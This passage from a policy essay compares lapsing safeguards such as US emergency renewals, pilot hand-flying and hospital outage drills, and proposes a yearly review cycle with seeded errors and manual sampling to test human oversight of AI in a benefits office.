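National emergency powers have also outlasted their expiry dates. Becky Little writes on History.com that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, the oldest being Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* lists the act's three main safeguards: emergencies would expire after a year unless renewed, Congress would consider ending them every six months, and Congress could end one at any time by a resolution that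 did not need the President's signature.

Fifty years later, the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows at least 45 emergencies in force on June 24, 2026. Twelve were more than 20 years old. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Presidents have kept renewing a 2003 emergency over Iraq, although a 2014 order ended its original provisions.

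Expiry removes emergencies that a President no longer wants. The one for the 2009 swine flu pandemic seems to have ended because nobody renewed it. But a President who wants to keep an emergency only has to publish a notice each year.

The six-monthly reviews required by the National Emergencies Act mostly did not happen. Under the act, as printed with the House rules, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote". The Congressional Research Service report *National Emergencies Act* explains that both chambers seem to read this as allowing a vote if someone introduces a resolution, not as requiring one.

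Congress lost the third safeguard after the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not cancel executive decisions on its own. To end an emergency, it now has to pass a resolution that the President can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end an emergency at the Mexican border, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions.

Dayton told a House subcommittee in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* that Congress had taken bipartisan action in nearly every case since it began reviewing emergencies in 2019. But the COVID-19 emergency appears to be the only one that Congress has ended, in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it. A Senate attempt to end the energy emergency of 2025 failed 47 to 51, according to PolicySoup's *S.J. Res. 71 (119th)* (2025).

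Some of this inaction may reflect agreement. Most of the emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, and a member of Congress who favors sanctions on North Korea has no reason to end the emergency they depend on. But without votes, no one can tell which emergencies Congress supports and which it has forgotten.

American emergencies and British military law both legally expire unless renewed, but they differ in who renews them. In Britain, the government needs the power and Parliament has to renew it, so the power ends if Parliament does nothing. In the United States, the President both uses the power and renews it, so it can continue for decades even if Congress does nothing.

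The House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a bill from June of that year, would end an emergency unless the President ordered its renewal and Congress passed a resolution approving it. Congress might still approve dozens of renewals a year with little thought, as the Commons did with its order in 2025, but opponents would no longer need two thirds of each chamber to stop a renewal.

### Keeping a skill in practice

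A legislature can vote to take back a power, but people who have lost a skill need time to recover it. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

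In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often. A rule from the same year requires pilots to practice specific maneuvers by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and flight with unreliable airspeed readings.

Regular practice seems to help pilots fly accurately by hand. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported a simulator test in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. But in a 2014 study of 16 airline pilots, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that hand control remained fairly good even among those who rarely practiced it. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Drills that only cover hand control could therefore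 miss the skills that fade most.

Neither study tested whether the requirements prevent accidents, and airliners crash so rarely that such an effect would be hard to see. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

Hospitals face the same problem when their electronic records fail. American rules on health data require them to plan for outages, and federal safety guidance recommends drills in which staff work from paper. Long outages are common enough to justify these precautions. Of the 50 health care institutions that Dean Sittig and colleagues surveyed for a 2014 study, 70% had suffered at least one unplanned outage of more than eight hours in the previous three years.

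The plans often fail in a real outage. In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 reports of patient safety problems linked to such outages. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the procedures for an outage or had none to follow. These reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often drills succeed. Nobody seems to have compared harm to patients between hospitals that drill often and those that rarely do. Even so, if a ward cannot get through a four-hour drill on paper, its managers learn before a real failure that they cannot safely switch the software off.

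### When a routine becomes a ceremony

Four conditions largely explain why some of these routines have more force than others.

| Routine | Who must act | If nobody acts | Is refusal affordable? | Does the other side notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner's declaration | The owner | The public may gain a right of way | Yes, the path simply stays private | Only if walkers read the notice or register |
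| Naval challenge | The objecting government | Others may take its silence as acceptance | For a strong navy; protests are cheap for anyone | Usually, and the annual list is public |
| British military law | Both Houses of Parliament | The power ends | Barely, since the forces need courts martial | Yes, ministers must defend the bill |
| US emergency powers | The President to renew, Congress to stop | The emergency expires, but renewal takes only a notice | Often, but Congress may need two thirds of each chamber | Seldom, because most reviews never happen |
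| Manual flying and outage drills | Staff and their managers | The skill fades | In a simulator or a drill, yes | A machine has nothing to notice |

An expiry date is weak protection if the person who benefits from a power can also extend it. Requiring someone else's approval makes it stronger, but only if a refusal is believable. Parliament's threat to let military discipline lapse, for example, became much less believable as the army became harder to do without.

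A legislature that keeps renewing a power can still get something in return for its consent. The number of renewals is therefore a poor measure of its control, just as an approval rate is a poor measure of a benefits officer's control. A better measure is what changed because someone had to request the renewal. Congress used an army funding bill to pass the Posse Comitatus Act, and the Lords have at least made ministers argue about barracks. The yearly notices about Iran require no such bargaining.

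Visibility matters most when someone might otherwise infer consent. A coastal state that sees a warship pass cannot easily claim that the warship's government agreed to the state's rules. Manual flying serves a different purpose, because an autopilot cannot infer consent. The pilot and the airline that will put her in command need to know that she can still fly the aircraft. For automated systems generally, announcing that people remain in charge would be little use without testing whether they can do the work.

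## What periodic human reassertion over AI would require

European and American rules already require human oversight of many automated systems, but they contain much less about testing whether that oversight works or reconsidering whether to keep a system.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help public authorities grant or withdraw benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

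Article 26 covers the organizations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep logs for at least six months, tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, has the same wording on who must carry out oversight.

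None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, notes that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

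The act also exempts high-risk systems already in use on the start date from these rules unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring program outside the rules indefinitely, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

Articles 14 and 26 set no date for reconsidering whether to use a system and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A piece published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies often point to an organizational chart and assume this satisfies Article 26.

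The 2025 Office of Management and Budget memo that Homeland Security applied to its surveillance towers requires US federal agencies to review high-impact AI systems periodically. The office presumes that software for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact if an agency relies on it as a principal basis for decisions. Agencies must schedule reassessments of high-impact systems, obtain comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system, and have a named official sign to accept the risk. They must also periodically train and assess the staff who use it. If an agency waives a requirement, its chief AI officer must recertify the waiver every year. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply.

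These rules are closer to periodic reassertion than the European ones, but each agency sets its own schedule and there is no pass mark for staff. The memo also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple points formula like Poland's might fall outside it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the memo and its predecessor under President Biden to the same decade of advocacy. So the basic approach has survived one change of president, though a future administration could withdraw it.

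Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply. FedScoop asked 28 of them about their progress and found that some had met the requirements, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The memo lists hiring among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office considers AI that helps evaluate applicants unlikely to qualify as high-impact.

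New York passed a stricter rule in 2024. The law's text, as published by the New York State Senate, required an impact assessment at least every two years and before any material change, signed by someone responsible for human review. According to Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical think-tank account, the state repealed this requirement in February 2025, enacted a new version that December, and repealed that two months later. Neither version took effect. The state kept a ban, due to expire in July 2028, on using AI to take over public employees' existing duties. That ban might stop a department from formally giving the welfare officer's decisions to a program, but it would do little to stop an officer from signing whatever the program recommends.

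### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that oversight rules protect people. He surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that overseers mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. They follow bad recommendations, and they often make decisions worse when they override good ones.

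Green's larger complaint is that the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. On this view, the officer's signature may leave claimants worse off, because the department might not have dared to buy the program without it.

A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first part of his argument. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

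Green proposes that an agency justify a system before relying on people to supervise it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. It could adopt the system only after public review and approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly urges leaders to decide whether to use AI at all before deciding how to use it.

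One reply is that agencies can fix the working conditions that make oversight fail, such as the Polish counselors' five-minute interviews. The child protection workers who set aside some high risk scores did reasonably well. But agencies often buy software to save time, so they may not want to spend the time saved on careful review.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes varying the human role with the risk. AI could handle routine tasks alone, but people would make the final decision in high-risk ones. This does not answer Green's argument, because the welfare officer already nominally makes the final decision.

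Green's proposal could also hold software to a higher standard than the people it replaces. Agencies don't have to prove that their unaided officials decide well, so a strict burden on algorithms could keep worse human decisions in place. The fair solution is to test both arrangements and compare the results.

In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported that radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common in that group. The trial tracked what happened to patients, which an override rate does not measure, but it did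 not track how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

Such trials take a lot of effort. Markus Langer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that anyone checking compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules has to choose between checklists, which are easy to use but may miss failures, and experiments, which take more work and depend on the setting.

Green's evidence also mostly concerns people who check outputs one at a time. Software may be better at that, as it was when Anthropic compared its automated check against 1,053 paid testers. People could leave some of the checking to software and still decide what a system may do, test whether it works, and withdraw it if it does not.

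### A yearly review cycle

Green would require justification before adoption. A department could repeat that justification every year in six steps:

1. The department issues a written grant that states what the program may do, which claims it covers and which official answers for it. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader suggests also recording what a system ranks, filters or sets as the default, because these choices shape a decision before anyone approves it.
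2. The grant has an expiry date, after which the program stops. A significant change to the program or its use ends the grant early.
3. Throughout the year, someone independent of the manager and the vendor plants seeded errors among the recommendations and counts how many the officers catch.
4. For a fixed period, part of the office works without the program.
5. A body that does not depend on the program decides whether to issue a new grant, and gives its reasons.
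6. The department publishes the grant, the test results and the reasons.

Airports already use seeded errors. Software adds fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This may also help screeners stay alert, because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

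Seeded errors can only test for mistakes someone has thought of. If nobody knows that the program misreads the files of people just out of hospital, nobody will plant that error. So the department should also have officers decide a random sample of claims throughout the year without seeing the score, and compare their decisions with the program's.

Manual work also helps keep officers in practice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics adopted AI. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

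The expiry date needs a safe fallback, or nobody will dare to let the program stop. A benefits office, for example, could continue payments unless an officer who has read the file decides to suspend one. If a committee then missed the deadline, some fraud would go undetected, but no claimant would lose rent money as a result.

### The cycle in one benefits office

Suppose a benefits office has five officers who each handle 40 claims a day, 20 days a month, for a total of 4,000 claims a month. The program recommends suspending 400 of them, or 10%, so each officer sees four such recommendations a day. At half an hour per file, reading them takes each officer two hours a day. This is already part of the officers' job, so it doesn't count as extra work for the review cycle.

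The officers decide 5% of claims, or 200 a month, without seeing the score. If an officer and the program disagree, a senior investigator reviews the claim before any payment changes. An outside auditor plants 20 errors a month. For four weeks a year, the office decides a fifth of its claims with the program switched off.

| Activity | Amount per year | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Manual decisions | 2,400 claims at 30 minutes each | 1,200 |
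| Second look at disagreements | 360 claims at 1 hour each | 360 |
| Writing and reviewing seeded errors | 240 errors at 90 minutes each | 360 |
| Trial without the program | 800 claims at 30 minutes each | 400 |
| Yearly decision and public report | One | 80 |
| Total | | 2,400 |

At $50 an hour, the cycle costs $120,000 a year, or $2.50 per claim. It takes about one and a half full-time staff.

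If officers catch fewer than 70% of the seeded errors in any quarter, the department must give each officer fewer claims and test again the next quarter. If they catch fewer than 70% again, the program stops recommending suspensions. With 60 seeded errors a quarter, an office that catches 80% on average would fall below the line by chance only about 2% of the time, while one that catches half would almost always fall below it.

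The same test is too imprecise to judge one officer, who sees only about 12 seeded errors a quarter. An officer who catches 80% of errors on average would still fall below the line about one time in five, so the department should judge individuals on a full year of results. It also needs to count how many good recommendations officers reject, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every error.

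Suppose 8% of the program's suspension recommendations are wrong, which is 32 a month. If officers catch 70% of them, about 10 wrongful suspensions still go out each month. If they catch only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked planted commands, about 28 go out. Raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 70% would prevent about 217 wrongful suspensions a year, at a cost of roughly $550 each. This assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that the cycle improves the officers' work.

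The office could not work entirely by hand. Reading the 1,000 claims it receives each week would take 500 hours, and five officers working 35 hours each have only 175 hours. Even the partial trial needs about three extra people for a month. If the grant lapsed, the officers could read at most 350 files a week and would have to let the other payments continue.

### Would manual work harm claimants?

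Manual decisions may be less accurate than the program's. Suppose officers working alone get 85% of claims right and the program gets 92% right. Of the 200 manual claims each month, the officers would get 30 wrong and the program would get 16 wrong. If nobody checked the officers' decisions, they would make 168 more mistakes a year than the program would.

The second look removes much of this harm. Suppose the officers and the program disagree on 30 of the 200 claims, with the officers wrong on 22 and the program wrong on eight, and both make the same mistake on eight other claims. Even if the senior investigator settles only 80% of the disagreements correctly, 14 mistakes remain, fewer than the 16 the program would make alone. The comparison also reveals eight of the program's errors each month.

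That result depends on the investigator judging the file independently instead of deferring to the score. The office would have to check this, because a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

The four-week trial is harder to defend. With the program off, officers would make about 56 more mistakes on the 800 claims. The department could delay any suspensions, run the program on the same claims afterward and review the disagreements, which would take about 120 more hours. This would better protect claimants, but some fraudulent payments would continue for up to a month.

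This solution would not work where a decision cannot wait or a mistake could kill someone. A police force should not ignore a reliable warning about a violent partner so that its officers can practice. It could train them on closed cases instead, though this would not show whether they could cope with a live caseload.

### Would renewal become routine?

An expiry date alone would not stop a committee from approving a new grant every year without thinking, as the yearly renewals under the National Emergencies Act show. The catch-rate rule is stronger because it takes effect without a vote. Having the city council decide, rather than the manager who relies on the program, also helps. The council should have to say which errors the manual sample found and what the department did about them, so that it cannot copy last year's reasons.

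Publishing the results would give claimants' lawyers and journalists something to challenge, if they read them. An outside auditor can keep the seeded errors from becoming easier to catch. But the department could still persuade the council to lower the 70% threshold, or reclassify the program so that the rule no longer applies.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes principles for institutions made up of AI agents, and these principles could also apply here. Under them, authority should depend on demonstrated performance and remain open to appeal, and people should revise rules as they learn how the rules work in practice. Törnberg also warns that performance measures can encourage conformity and gaming. The principles are untested, but they suggest that a department should review its tests as well as its program.

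None of the six steps prevents a legislature from abolishing the cycle. New York repealed its assessments twice before any agency had to carry one out.

### Would competitors who skip it gain?

Unlike a benefits office, a lender has competitors. With the same number of applications, it would also pay $2.50 for each and need extra staff during the trial period, so rivals that skipped the cycle could offer faster or cheaper loans.

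The cycle itself offers no good way to offset this competitive disadvantage. Publishing test results might win over some customers, but most people choosing a loan compare interest rates. A law that applied to every lender would remove most of the disadvantage within one country. Under the EU's current rules, though, a lender with an old and unchanged system would avoid even the basic oversight duties that lenders with newer systems must meet.

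A lender could voluntarily keep just the seeded errors, which take 360 hours a year and cost $18,000, or about 38 cents per application. They would show whether its reviewers still catch mistakes. But if the lender gave up manual work and the trial period to save money, it could find out that its reviewers were failing and have nobody ready to take over.
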